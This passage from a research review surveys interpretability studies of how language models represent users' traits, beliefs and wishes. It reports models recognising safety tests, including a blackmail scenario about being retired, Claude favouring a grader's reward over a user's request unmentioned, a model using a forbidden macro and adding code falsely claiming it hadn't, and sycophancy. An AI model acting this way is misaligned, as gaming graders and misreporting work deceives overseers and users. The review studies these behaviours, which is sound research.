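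Huang and colleagues also asked why Llama-3.1 8B refuses harmful requests, such as a request for bomb-making instructions. The model's own explanations usually cited the user's safety, but about half of the decoder's answers mentioned legal liability. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description that included legal contexts and responsibility. The researchers count this as independent support. But the same description also covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept might be active for many harmless requests too. A comparison with harmless requests would test this.

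In the same study, the decoder often detected that the model was about to give dangerous instructions after a trick prompt. This result concerns the content of the request, and does not show that the model represented the user's reason for making it.

### Descriptions without a question

A question can suggest its own answer. Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed at Anthropic, avoid this by describing an activation without any question about it. One model, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a short text. A second, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to rebuild the activation as ĥ. Training rewards both for making the squared distance between h and ĥ small. The researchers report the share of variance explained:

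1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

A score of 0 means that reconstructing the activation from the text is no more accurate than always guessing the average activation, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This method uncovered an error in how a large commercial model represented a user. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. One reply was in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. References to Russian appeared even before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue in the message.

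Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this in three ways. First, they replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still replied in Russian. Second, in five conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual reply well before the model used it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. Third, they found training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language, which would have taught the model to look for signs of a user's "real" language.

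### A description of someone's purpose

These tools have come closest to describing the purpose of the person behind a prompt in a safety test. Claude learns that an engineer is going to retire it and that he is having an affair, which gives Claude an opportunity for blackmail. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning contained no suspicion that it was being tested. However, one description of its activations attributed an aim to whoever wrote the scenario, with the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

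Nobody can observe the model's belief directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether mentions of a test rose and fell when they should:

- They compared tests with ordinary use, taking descriptions at 50 random points in each conversation and flagging the conversation if any of them mentioned a test. This flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions, and more than 5% of conversations in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, Claude never wrote that it suspected a test.
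- They steered the model towards or away from a direction for being tested. On all six evaluations they tried, mentions of a test rose with the first and fell with the second.
- They rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. Mentions fell or stayed level in every one, though several of the differences were within noise.

These checks are good evidence that the descriptions track whether the model recognises a test, but they do not address the claim about manipulation. A model can recognise a test by its format, as when some descriptions named the benchmark, without representing what the test's author wants. Test designers are also a special kind of user. Nothing here shows that a model distinguishes an ordinary person with a harmful purpose from one with a harmless one.

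The same team also saw a decoder produce a made-up purpose. They retrained their verbaliser to answer questions and asked it about a request for ways to bypass electronic locks. Its answer was that users deliberately choose the phrase "C4YOURSELF" because it is memorable, which nothing in the request supported. Simple rewording of the questions also changed the scores of such decoders by about ten percentage points.

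### Can a fluent decoder make things up?

Like any powerful probe, a decoder may reconstruct the user's message from the activations and draw its own inference about the user, instead of reporting what the model assumes. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that a model given only the original text matched or beat decoders on common tests.

This is a particular problem for reading user models. A decoder could recover the question about mixing cleaning products and then infer for itself why someone would ask it. If the decoder started as a copy of the subject model, its inference would probably match the subject's and so pass the consistency test. A decoder built from a different model would be less likely to match by coincidence, and *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) shows how to train one.

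A stricter test keeps the words the same while the model's state differs. *current activation oracles are hard to use*, a LessWrong post, describes such a test of the decoders from *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), which were trained on more varied tasks. The testers gave Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model, maths problems that were either complete or missing information. They took activations from neutral phrases that appeared in its reasoning in both cases, such as "That means we only need to". In 53 of 54 pairs, the decoder gave the same classification for the complete problem and the incomplete one.

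Another test in the post used questions where the model changed its answer to suit a preference the user had hinted at, without mentioning the user in its reasoning. The testers asked the decoder several things, including what the model thought the user's answer was. The decoder separated ten such replies from ten ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.60. A probe reached 0.77, but only on its own training data, so it is unclear how much of this information the activations contained. In one case the decoders did read something beyond the text, detecting slight steering towards talking like a pirate before the change was visible in the output.

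*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* recommends routinely running the decoder without activations. If it still reports that a user is planning harm, the report came from the question or from what the decoder learned in training. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes training on better conversations and supplying activations from several layers and positions, which may fix the decoder's faults.

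Natural language autoencoders aren't given a question that could hint at an answer, but they also make false claims at a substantial rate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were right more often than specific details, and that claims repeated at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. They could establish this only for claims about the text, which anyone can check, and nobody knows whether the same patterns hold for claims about a user's purpose.

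*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the reconstruction score used in training compares vectors, so a false description can score well if it leads the reconstructor to the right vector. The examples used at the start of training also affect how plausible the autoencoder's claims are. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a language-model judge found 7.6% of an autoencoder's claims plausible, but only 0.7% when training had started from implausible descriptions.

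The evidence is better for descriptions of a writer's traits. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to identify the age group of bloggers and the native language of people who had written essays in English. For almost all 32 wordings of the request, it was more accurate when it saw descriptions of its own activations than when it saw the text itself. Reconstructing the text could not alone produce this gain, though the verbaliser may have added its own inferences. The more capable Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so this advantage may be limited to weaker models.

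Bazzani and Mossing also reduced false claims by having a language model reward true statements about the text and penalise false ones in a short final stage of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

Their changes did not help determine whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. A description would have to include what the model would have done without the hint, and they suggest that activations may contain little such information. The same problem would arise if a description of a refusal mentioned that the user seemed dangerous, since the model might have refused anyway because of the topic. To find out, researchers would have to remove the suspicion, by editing the conversation or the activations, and see whether the model then answered.

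## What the model takes the user to know and believe

A model may have to track what a character in a story believes, what a user says they believe, or what a user knows or misunderstands without saying so. Unstated knowledge matters most for dual-use requests. Someone who asks whether adding vinegar makes bleach clean better probably doesn't know that the mixture gives off chlorine gas. A model that inferred this would have a reason to start with a warning, and some evidence that the user just wants to clean. Most of the research, however, is about characters in stories.

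### A character who misses a swap

Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs and other mental states "theory of mind", and often test it with stories in which someone holds a false belief. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used one about a barista called Noor. She fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker then swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version of the story but not in the other. Each version comes with one of two statements:

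| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement | True in fact? | Does Noor believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | No |
| No | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | No |
| No | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | Yes |

Zhu and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations of Mistral-7B's attention heads. Probes on many heads could detect whether the statement was true. Most probes did no better than guessing at whether the character believed it, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80% accurate.

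A word-count baseline, which adds up a fixed score for each word, could not separate the two rows where Noor believes the statement from the two where she doesn't. The two pairs contain the same words overall, so their total scores are equal. No cut-off can therefore have both rows of one pair above it and both rows of the other below it, and the baseline can get at most three of the four rows right.

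The researchers then steered the model along a direction associated with false statements that the character believes. Mistral's accuracy on questions about false beliefs rose from 33% to 66%, while random directions had almost no effect. The share of stories it got right in both versions, a stricter measure, rose from 31% to 58%. In a second model, DeepSeek-7B, accuracy on false beliefs rose from 47% to 74%, but the share right in both versions only rose from 37% to 38%, because steering had mostly pushed the model towards one kind of answer.

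Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024) repeated the probing on models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters in *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models*. Probes were 95% accurate on the facts even for the smallest model. Accuracy on the character's belief rose with model size, to about 80% for Llama-2-13B, and was up to 29 percentage points higher in versions trained to follow instructions. This accuracy fell when the researchers added ten random tokens or an irrelevant second statement, neither of which should affect a robust representation of what Noor believes. In a later version of the study, *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (2025), they added control tasks and concluded that the representations are brittle but are not by-products of spurious correlations.

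These models date from 2023, and their scores are out of date. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found that larger models in the newer OLMo2 family are more accurate on false-belief tasks. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) report that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no errors on a simple test of what a character could see.

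High scores on theory of mind benchmarks may not require a model to simulate anyone's mind. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) found that small models could score well after training on example answers, without step-by-step reasoning about mental states. Low scores can also understate how well a model reasons about beliefs. According to *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026), most of the remaining failures come from losing track of events, and the gap in reasoning about beliefs is much smaller once models have a reliable record of what happened.

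### How a model looks up a belief

Later work has moved from whether a probe can read a belief to how the model computes one. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the process in Llama-3-70B. In one of their stories, Bob fills one opaque container with beer, Carla fills another with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. Asked what Carla believes her container holds, the model reaches "coffee" in four stages:

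1. In layers 20 to 34, the activations for each character and container carry a marker for their order of appearance. Bob is the first character and Carla the second.
2. By layers 33 to 38, these markers have reached the drinks. The activations at "coffee" now link it to the second character and the second container.
3. At the end of the question, the model uses the markers for Carla and her container to look back through the story. It retrieves only the fact that the answer is the second drink.
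4. Between layers 52 and 56, it looks back again and retrieves the word "coffee".

To check this account, the researchers copied activations from the end of another prompt, where the correct answer was "tea" and tea was the first drink in the story. When they copied them after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. When they copied them between layers 34 and 52, it answered "beer", which wasn't the correct answer to either prompt. The activations in those layers must have represented "the first drink", which was beer in the original story.

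The researchers also added sentences about who could observe whom. When Bob could observe Carla, the model did a further lookup that let it use information about her actions to answer questions about his beliefs.

In these stories a character either knows what a container holds or doesn't know, so nobody has a false belief. Steele and colleagues studied direct conflicts between belief and fact, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." In models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, they found that the same small part of the activations controls which colour the model gives, whether it is reporting the character's belief or the fact. A different part, at the end of the question, selects which of the two it reports. When they removed the belief-selecting part from OLMo-2-7B, accuracy on questions about the character's belief fell from 96% to zero.

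The model largely uses the same storage for beliefs that the text states and beliefs that it has to infer from what a character saw. But it seems to look up a belief when a question calls for it, instead of keeping a separate record of what each person thinks. If it handles users' beliefs the same way, a probe could miss a belief that the model would work out when asked.

### When the user states a belief

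Researchers have studied users' stated beliefs mostly through sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven open-weight models of about 7 billion parameters multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects. Before each question they inserted a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B". The models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average.

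To find where the user's opinion took effect, the researchers applied the model's final output step to the activations at every layer, which shows which answer is ahead at that layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, neither answer was clearly ahead in the first ten. Without an opinion, the correct answer pulled ahead between layers 16 and 19. When the user stated one, the correct answer never gained a strong lead, and the user's answer became dominant at about layer 19.

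They also swapped activations between prompts with and without an opinion. Inserting activations from the neutral prompt cut Llama's sycophancy by 36%. But they made this swap at layer 32, the last one, where the activations already largely determine the answer, so the result is weak evidence about where the opinion takes effect.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) argues that when a model agrees with a user's false claim, it has detected the error rather than missed it. In 12 open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, many of the attention heads that responded most to whether an isolated claim was true were also among those that responded most to whether a user's opinion was right. Silencing these shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging facts barely changed, from 69% to 70%. When Meta updated Llama-3.1-70B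 to Llama-3.3-70B, sycophancy fell tenfold but the shared heads remained.

This is compatible with the finding that the correct answer never becomes dominant, because a model could contain a signal that Sydney is not the capital of Australia without favouring Canberra.

It is less clear that the signal concerns the user, because the model may represent that a claim is false without representing that the user is mistaken. Pandey identified the sycophancy heads by comparing prompts where the user's opinion was wrong with prompts where it was right, so the comparison would also pick out heads that detect any false sentence. The sycophancy heads overlap with the heads that respond to isolated claims, which involve no user, and this fits that explanation.

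The internal pattern behind sycophancy also differs between models. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared giving in on a fact with adopting a user's opinion. A probe trained on the factual cases and tested on the opinions had an AUROC of 0.91 in Gemma-3-12B but only 0.61 in Llama-3.1-8B. These probes read the end of the model's reply, so they detect whether the model gave in, not what it took the user to believe.

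### Do models register claimed expertise?

Wang and colleagues also had users introduce themselves as beginners, as having intermediate knowledge, or as experts such as professors. Each model's rate of agreement varied by no more than 4.4 percentage points across these groups. The researchers argue that this is because the models do not encode the user's expertise at all.

Their evidence for that explanation is limited. They projected activations from Llama's last layer onto the directions of greatest variance, and the three levels of expertise overlapped. A smaller difference could still exist in another direction or at an earlier layer, and they did not train a probe to look for it. The prompts state the expertise outright, so the activations probably retain some trace of it. The behavioural result supports only the narrower conclusion that claiming expertise did not make these models more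 likely to accept a wrong answer. Claiming expertise might still affect how technical an explanation is.

### What a user knows without saying so

There is little direct evidence that models track what a particular user knows or misunderstands. No published study seems to have used a probe to read a specific unstated misunderstanding from a model's activations. The closest substitute is the education probes from the attribute studies, but a person's education is a poor predictor of whether they know that mixing bleach and vinegar is dangerous.

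Studies of tutoring measure only behaviour. *MUSE* (2026) tested language models as tutors on programming problems with several valid solutions. When they first asked for the student's approach, three models were about 12 to 20 percentage points more likely to support it if it was correct. But asking did not reliably make tutors respond to the student's own approach, especially when the student's reasoning was wrong. These students had described their approach, so a misunderstanding that a student never mentions should be even harder to address.

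Even a correct inference about what someone knows may not affect a model's other answers. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested 21 models on 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary takes the can to a supermarket cashier. The models answered three questions about each story:

- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
- Will she pay for the chips or report the mould?
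- If she pays, is that reasonable?

GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were all more than 95% accurate at judging what a person was aware of, but at least 30 percentage points less accurate at predicting what the person would do. Accuracy was generally lower still when models judged whether the behaviour was reasonable. Only o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, exceeded 80% on predicting behaviour, scoring 84.1%. GPT-3.5 scored 7.6%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it must have consistently predicted that people would act on information they didn't have. GPT-5 was the newest model in the updated results, so the gap may have narrowed in the leading systems of December 2026.

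Steele and colleagues' findings suggest one explanation. In their experiments, the end of the question determines whether the model uses a character's belief or the facts. "Is Mary aware of the mould?" is about her point of view, but a question about whether she will pay contains no word about belief, so the model may answer from the facts. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation. If it is right, it would also apply to chatbots, because users rarely ask what they themselves know. A model could likewise represent what a user intends without acting on it.

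### From characters to users

These findings plausibly apply to users too. A conversation is a text with participants, and a model could treat the user as one more character. The storage that Steele and colleagues found is general enough to work for both stated and inferred beliefs. Andreas's conjecture also covers both a text's author and the people it mentions.

In the story, the narrator states that Noor did not see the swap, but in a live conversation the model often has to work out what the user has seen or read. The lookups that Prakash and colleagues traced retrieve a word that is already in the text, such as "coffee". The question about vinegar and bleach contains no statement that the mixture is safe, so the model can't look that belief up and would have to infer it from general knowledge about who asks such questions.

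Behavioural tests also show that models treat users and other people differently. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, gave 15 models first-person statements such as "I believe that cracking your knuckles will give you arthritis", then asked whether the speaker held that belief, in the form "Do I believe...?" The correct answer is always yes. The models were right 92.1% of the time when the belief was true, but only 54.4% when it was false. When a false belief belonged to someone else, such as James or Mary, they were right 80.7% of the time.

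The models may have represented the user's belief despite this gap. Companies train chatbots to correct users' errors, so a model may have answered whether the claim was true instead of whether the user believed it. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. Still, the results show that a model that succeeds with a character may not succeed with the user.

Wang and colleagues found that models agreed with an expert's wrong opinion more often when it was stated in the first person ("I believe") than in the third person ("they believe"). The difference averaged 13.6 percentage points across the seven models and all levels of expertise.

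Researchers could use Steele and colleagues' method to test directly whether the model uses the same mechanism for users' beliefs as for characters' beliefs. They could find the part of the activations that selects Anna's belief in stories, then check whether it also selects the user's belief after "I believe the cup is blue". In a harder test, the user would mention painting the cup blue and leaving the room before someone repainted it. If changing the same part of the activations also changed the model's advice about the cup, even when the user hadn't asked about beliefs, that would be good evidence of a shared mechanism.

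## What the user wants from a message

A person who shows a chatbot a birdhouse they have just built may want praise, or may want to know what is wrong with it. Users normally signal this kind of goal, called communicative intent, so it should be the easiest kind to find inside a model. Kwon looked for representations of it in six open-weight models of up to 14 billion parameters. The results are the most direct evidence so far that language models represent something a user wants. They also suggest that a model can represent what the user wants and still give the wrong kind of reply.

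### Two messages with the same ending

Kwon wrote pairs of messages in which only the opening shows what the sender wants. One begins "I don't usually share what I make, but I'm proud of this one." The other begins "Be blunt, I'd rather hear the flaws now than after I publish." Both end "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." Kwon used eight phrasings of each wish and 60 objects. The probe received activations from the position just before the reply, so it could succeed only if the model had carried information forward from the opening.

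Kwon trained the probe on seven of the eight pairs of phrasings and tested it on the remaining pair, to keep it from relying on words such as "blunt". A word-count baseline under the same conditions was right 48% of the time, no better than guessing. In Qwen2.5-3B, a small model with 36 layers, the probe was right 74% of the time at layer 6, 94% at layer 18 and 100% at layer 24. Probes trained on shuffled labels never exceeded 61% at these layers. The probe reached 100% in all six models.

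The rise in the probe's accuracy from layer to layer also suggests that the model infers what the user wants from the opening instead of just passing on its words. When Kwon deliberately let the vocabulary reveal the answer, the probe scored 100% even at layer 6, but with unfamiliar phrasings it needed deeper layers.

The same probes scored 99% in versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B that had been trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. This fits Andreas's conjecture that learning to predict text can lead a model to represent the writer's intentions.

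### Simpler explanations

"Be blunt" is an instruction and "I'm proud of this one" is not, so the probe might only detect whether the message contains an instruction. To test this, Kwon wrote a version in which both senders make a request, and one asks the model to "please just celebrate this with me". On this version, the probe scored between about 90% and 100% in the four models tested, compared with 69% for the word-count baseline.

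Activations just before a reply also contain information about what the model is about to write, so a probe might detect the planned reply instead of what the user wants. Qwen2.5-3B's replies are evidence against this, because the model offered unwanted feedback to about a third of the people who wanted recognition, yet the probe classified their messages correctly.

In a harder test, the sender never says what they want. Mentioning that an item is a birthday present for their mother suggests they want appreciation, while mentioning a portfolio suggests they want scrutiny. The probe was right 87% to 95% of the time across the six models, and 93% of the time in the larger Qwen2.5-32B. The word-count baseline scored 65%, so vocabulary alone partly predicts the answer in this test.

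Birthday presents are also a warmer subject than portfolios, and a probe might respond to that warmth, particularly since *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) found representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kwon trained a probe only on warm messages, where warmth could not separate the two wishes, and tested it on neutral ones. The probe was right 83% of the time in Qwen2.5-3B but only 63% in Llama-3.1-8B. Training on neutral messages and testing on warm ones gave 75% to 80% accuracy. The probe must have used something besides warmth, but Llama's 63% is not far above guessing, so the direction that marks the wish seems to shift with the context.

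Kwon also tested whether probes could detect if people describing a difficulty wanted support or practical help, again when they hadn't said which. The probes scored 71% to 86% across the six models, while predictions from word counts scored 57%. This result is more modest than the birdhouse one, and probably a better guide to how well models represent users' unstated wishes.

### Giving people what they want

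Kwon tested whether the models acted on a user's desire for recognition by counting how often they didn't offer feedback. Kwon steered some of the models along the direction for recognition.

| Model | Respected the wish by default | Respected it when steered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
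| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

The count used a list of phrases that offer feedback. It matched the majority judgment of three human raters, one of them the study's author, on 88% of 60 sampled replies.

The first three models' replies depended on what the user wanted, but much less reliably than the probe's answers did. These models gave feedback on 68% to 80% of the messages in which the user asked for criticism and on 35% to 43% of those in which the user wanted recognition. Kwon describes them as discarding the user's intent, which seems too strong.

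The other three models show little gap, and size alone does not explain the difference. Phi-3.5-mini is one of the smallest models in the group and follows the wish most often, while Qwen2.5-32B follows it only 78% of the time. Kwon's planned test of whether the models that follow the wish more often also align their representation of it more closely with the opening words of a reply was inconclusive. Some models may have a stronger tendency to offer feedback.

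An explicit instruction about the user's intent worked almost as well as steering, raising the rate in Qwen2.5-3B from 65% to 93%. A vaguer instruction to "consider what this person is looking for" lowered it to 45%, apparently because it prompted the model to help.

### How much the steering shows

Kwon first tried steering at layer 24, where the probe was most accurate, using the difference between the average activations for the two wishes. Strengthening this vector tended to increase unwanted feedback instead of reducing it. Steering worked after Kwon switched to using the probe's weights as the direction and applied them at layer 30. Kwon did not test these changes separately, so it is unclear which one mattered.

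The successful direction had only a slightly larger effect than the strongest random direction. Kwon steered Qwen2.5-3B on 24 messages. Steering towards criticism produced 17 replies that offered feedback, and steering towards recognition produced 3, a difference of 14. The largest difference among 48 random directions of the same length was 13. In Qwen2.5-7B, the corresponding differences were 16 and 15. Most random directions had much smaller effects, but such a narrow margin is weak support for the claim that the effect is specific to the successful direction.

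The 98% in the table also applies only to the first 40 tokens of each reply. When Qwen2.5-3B was pushed towards recognition, 3 of 24 replies still offered feedback at 45 tokens, and 17 of 24 did at 100 tokens. The model congratulated the user and then went back to giving advice. In Qwen2.5-7B the effect lasted, and it was just as large when Kwon ignored the first sentence of every reply.

Steering strongly enough to stop unwanted feedback also made the models less likely to give feedback that users had explicitly requested. Among users who asked for criticism, the share who received it fell from 77% to 7% in one Qwen model, from 80% to 12% in the other, and from 68% to 42% in Llama-3.1-8B.

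Steering may have changed what the model took the user to want, overriding the words "be blunt", or it may have suppressed criticism whatever the user wanted. Kwon prefers the first explanation because the steering direction was nearly at right angles to a direction that separates replies with feedback from replies without it (the cosine was 0.09 to 0.13, where 0 is a right angle and 1 is the same direction). But Kwon estimated the feedback direction from a limited set of replies, and a noisy estimate would lower the cosine even if the two directions were closely related. Asking the steered model what the user wanted would be a more direct test. If it answered "praise" when the user had asked for bluntness, that would show that steering had changed the model's stated belief about the user as well as the way it replies.

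Steering between support and practical help had no effect specific to the learned direction. That direction changed the number of replies offering solutions by 6 in one model and 11 in another, but random directions changed it by as much as 19 and 16. Steering did work for a related contrast, between people who want to vent and people who want a problem solved. It increased how often Qwen2.5-3B respected the wish to vent from 70% to 98%. However, word counts alone could correctly classify 79% of these messages, so this result is weaker evidence that the model represents anything beyond vocabulary.

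### Why the wish is readable before steering works

In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe scored 100% at layer 24, but steering there barely changed the model's behaviour, from 65% by default to 67%. Steering at layer 28 raised the figure to 100%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe scored 99% at layer 10, but steering had a clear effect only from layer 14 onward.

One explanation is that the model infers the wish first and composes its reply later. When Kwon applied Qwen's final output step to the activations at each layer, words that open an acknowledgement, such as "congratulations", became likely only at layer 28. Removing the contribution of any one late attention head made almost no difference, so no single component seems to connect the wish to the reply.

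Alternatively, later layers may undo an early intervention by attending to the user's message, which the steering left unchanged. This can't be the full explanation, because steering worked in Llama even when more than half of the model's layers came after the intervention.

Kwon points out that probes often succeed at earlier layers than steering does, including for properties that models act on. The delay alone therefore does not show that a model ignores the wish. Comparing this delay with the delay for a property that models do act on would show whether it is unusual.

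All of these results come from short, templated messages with only two options for what the user wants. As a check, Kwon wrote 23 freer messages, including one in which the user is six months sober and wants to tell somebody, and the probe trained on templates classified all of them correctly. But real users often want several things at once, such as encouragement and one useful suggestion, and a probe with two labels cannot represent that.

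### Wishes that change during a conversation

Many goals take several messages to explain, and users revise them along the way. Someone might ask for a cheap hotel in the north of a city and later decide on the centre. In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) studied such requests using eight open-weight models, the largest with about 70 billion parameters, and two collections of dialogues in which people look for hotels, restaurants and other services.

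Just before a model searched the database, linear probes on its activations could identify which service the user wanted, with F1 scores of 93 to 98 out of 100. They could also identify which features the user had specified, such as price or area, with scores of 75 to 81. Probes identified a feature's exact value, such as "north", 96% to 99% of the time from the words where the user had given it, but only 18% to 31% of the time from activations just before the search, three turns later. When Dokme and Heck supplied the name of the feature, that accuracy rose to between 62% and 94%. The models seem to keep track of which features the user has specified and look up the exact values when they need them, much as they look up a character's belief in a story.

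When the user changes their mind, the old value and the new one both stay in the conversation, and probes did little better than guessing at which was current. The models themselves sometimes did much better. Dokme and Heck wrote pairs of dialogues that differed only in a final cue about which value applied, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama got both dialogues right in 72% of pairs. It must have used information that the probes missed.

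The user's outdated wishes also caused some of the errors. Dokme and Heck took cases where a model had searched for a value the user had since replaced, and stopped the model from attending to the earlier mention of that value. This corrected 17 of 28 errors (61%) in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 47 of 121 (39%) in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Blocking attention to unrelated text corrected only 7% to 11%.

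In other cases the models left out a feature the user had asked for, which the Qwen model did 687 times. In 197 of those cases, measurements suggested that it represented the feature and did not favour a wrong value. When the researchers added just the feature's name to the search, the model filled in the right value in 93% of these 197 cases. The test was partly circular, because they had also used the feature's name to sort the errors. Still, the result resembles the birdhouse one in that the user's wish is present in the activations but missing from the response.

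Dokme and Heck then used the probe in a controller that decided which features to include in a search and took their values from the user's words. Averaged over five models, the share of searches that exactly matched the user's request rose from 32% to 62%, and the share of tasks completed rose from 27% to 37%. In replays on two of the models, the controller also beat versions that used only the visible text. This is good evidence that the activations held useful information about the request that the text-based rules did not capture.

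Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, trained probes on model activations to detect whether a user had said enough for the model to do the task. In 423 conversations where the user revealed one requirement per message, the probes had an AUROC of about 0.93 in four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, no better than a word-count classifier. Probes trained on single questions failed on these conversations, usually classifying the request as complete one or two messages too early.

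Kamiński and colleagues also used their probe to make the models ask a clarifying question whenever a request seemed incomplete. This did not reliably improve the final answers. Perfect detection of incomplete requests raised the success rate by at most eight percentage points over the probe, so a better detector would not have helped much. The bigger problem was that the models used the clarifications poorly.

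### The next step in a task

In agent tasks, where a model works through many steps, researchers often use "goal" to mean what the model is about to do. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-Coder-32B lists of two to four programming operations, such as checking a list for palindromes. To look for the next operation in the outputs of 122 attention heads, they inserted those outputs into a separate run of the same model and asked what operation was taking place. The answer matched the code written in the original run about 60% of the time when the outputs came from the end of the previous line, and over 90% of the time when they came from three tokens before the operation began.

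When Sen Sharma and colleagues moved the same outputs from a Python program to a C++ program, the model carried out the same operation in C++ in up to 96% of cases. The representation therefore specified the operation but not the exact code.

The model repeatedly retrieved this goal from the user's instructions instead of carrying it forward from token to token. Sen Sharma and colleagues showed this by replacing what a larger set of 250 attention heads read from the task description with activations from a different list of operations. The model switched to the next operation on the other list about 94% of the time.

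This is strong evidence that a model represents the task a user has set, but the user had written out every step. A representation of "check for palindromes" doesn't have to include whether the user is doing homework or cleaning up a database. The model also couldn't learn that purpose by re-reading the instructions, because they don't mention it.

### Evidence from Claude

Laboratories have published less about how models represent what a user wants than about how they represent a user's traits or the possibility that they are being tested. In one small experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made a user's request conflict with what a grader rewards. The user asked for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude always gave an odd number without the formula, but when the formula was present it almost always gave an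 even one and never mentioned the reward.

The researchers' natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into text, produced descriptions in which even numbers earned a reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in these descriptions, converted the text back into activations and steered Claude with the difference. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often than when steered with a random vector. So Claude's activations contained information about what the grader would reward, and this information affected whether the user got what they had asked for. The setting is artificial, and the researchers note that Claude's behaviour on this prompt is brittle.

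A similar conflict arose while Anthropic was training Claude Mythos Preview. One task prohibited macros, a kind of programming shortcut, but the model used one and added a line of code declaring that it hadn't. The descriptions of its activations included references to a grader and to the line as a way to mislead that grader.

The same tool gives some idea of how often Claude draws conclusions about why someone is asking. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the tool's descriptions suggested that Claude was aware of being tested on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming tasks, but in under 1% of real conversations on claude.ai. These percentages are useful for comparing the two settings, but they don't measure how confident Claude was in any one case.

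### Wanting criticism and having a plan

Suppose two people send the same birdhouse design and ask for blunt criticism. One made the design and wants to improve it. The other is passing off a colleague's design as their own and wants material to humiliate the colleague. They have the same communicative intent, so Kwon's probe should produce the same output for both.

The second, like the person planning harm in the cleaning example, has good reason to hide the plan. Kwon's messages always contain a clue to the wish, even in the versions where the sender doesn't state it. A message with a hidden purpose may contain no clue to it, or a false one.

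The portfolio and birthday messages mention a further purpose, what the user will do with the object, and the model infers from it what kind of reply they want. Recognising a dangerous request would require the reverse inference, from the kind of reply the user wants to a purpose they have not disclosed. That is much harder, because one request can serve many purposes.

A variant of Kwon's design could test this. Every message would ask for blunt criticism of the same birdhouse, and an earlier remark would hint at either a wish to improve it or a grudge against its maker. Researchers would hold out some of the hints, as Kwon held out phrasings, and run a word-count baseline. They would also need to check that the probe detects what the user plans to do with the criticism and not just hostility.

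## Whether harm probes read the user's purpose or the content of the request

Many papers report that language models encode "harmful intent", but researchers usually label the requests rather than the people who send them. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting what a request asks for, without detecting whether the user plans to hurt someone. Evidence that models represent such a plan would show that they represent the kind of further purpose that Kwon's birdhouse messages don't test.

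### How researchers label "harmful intent"

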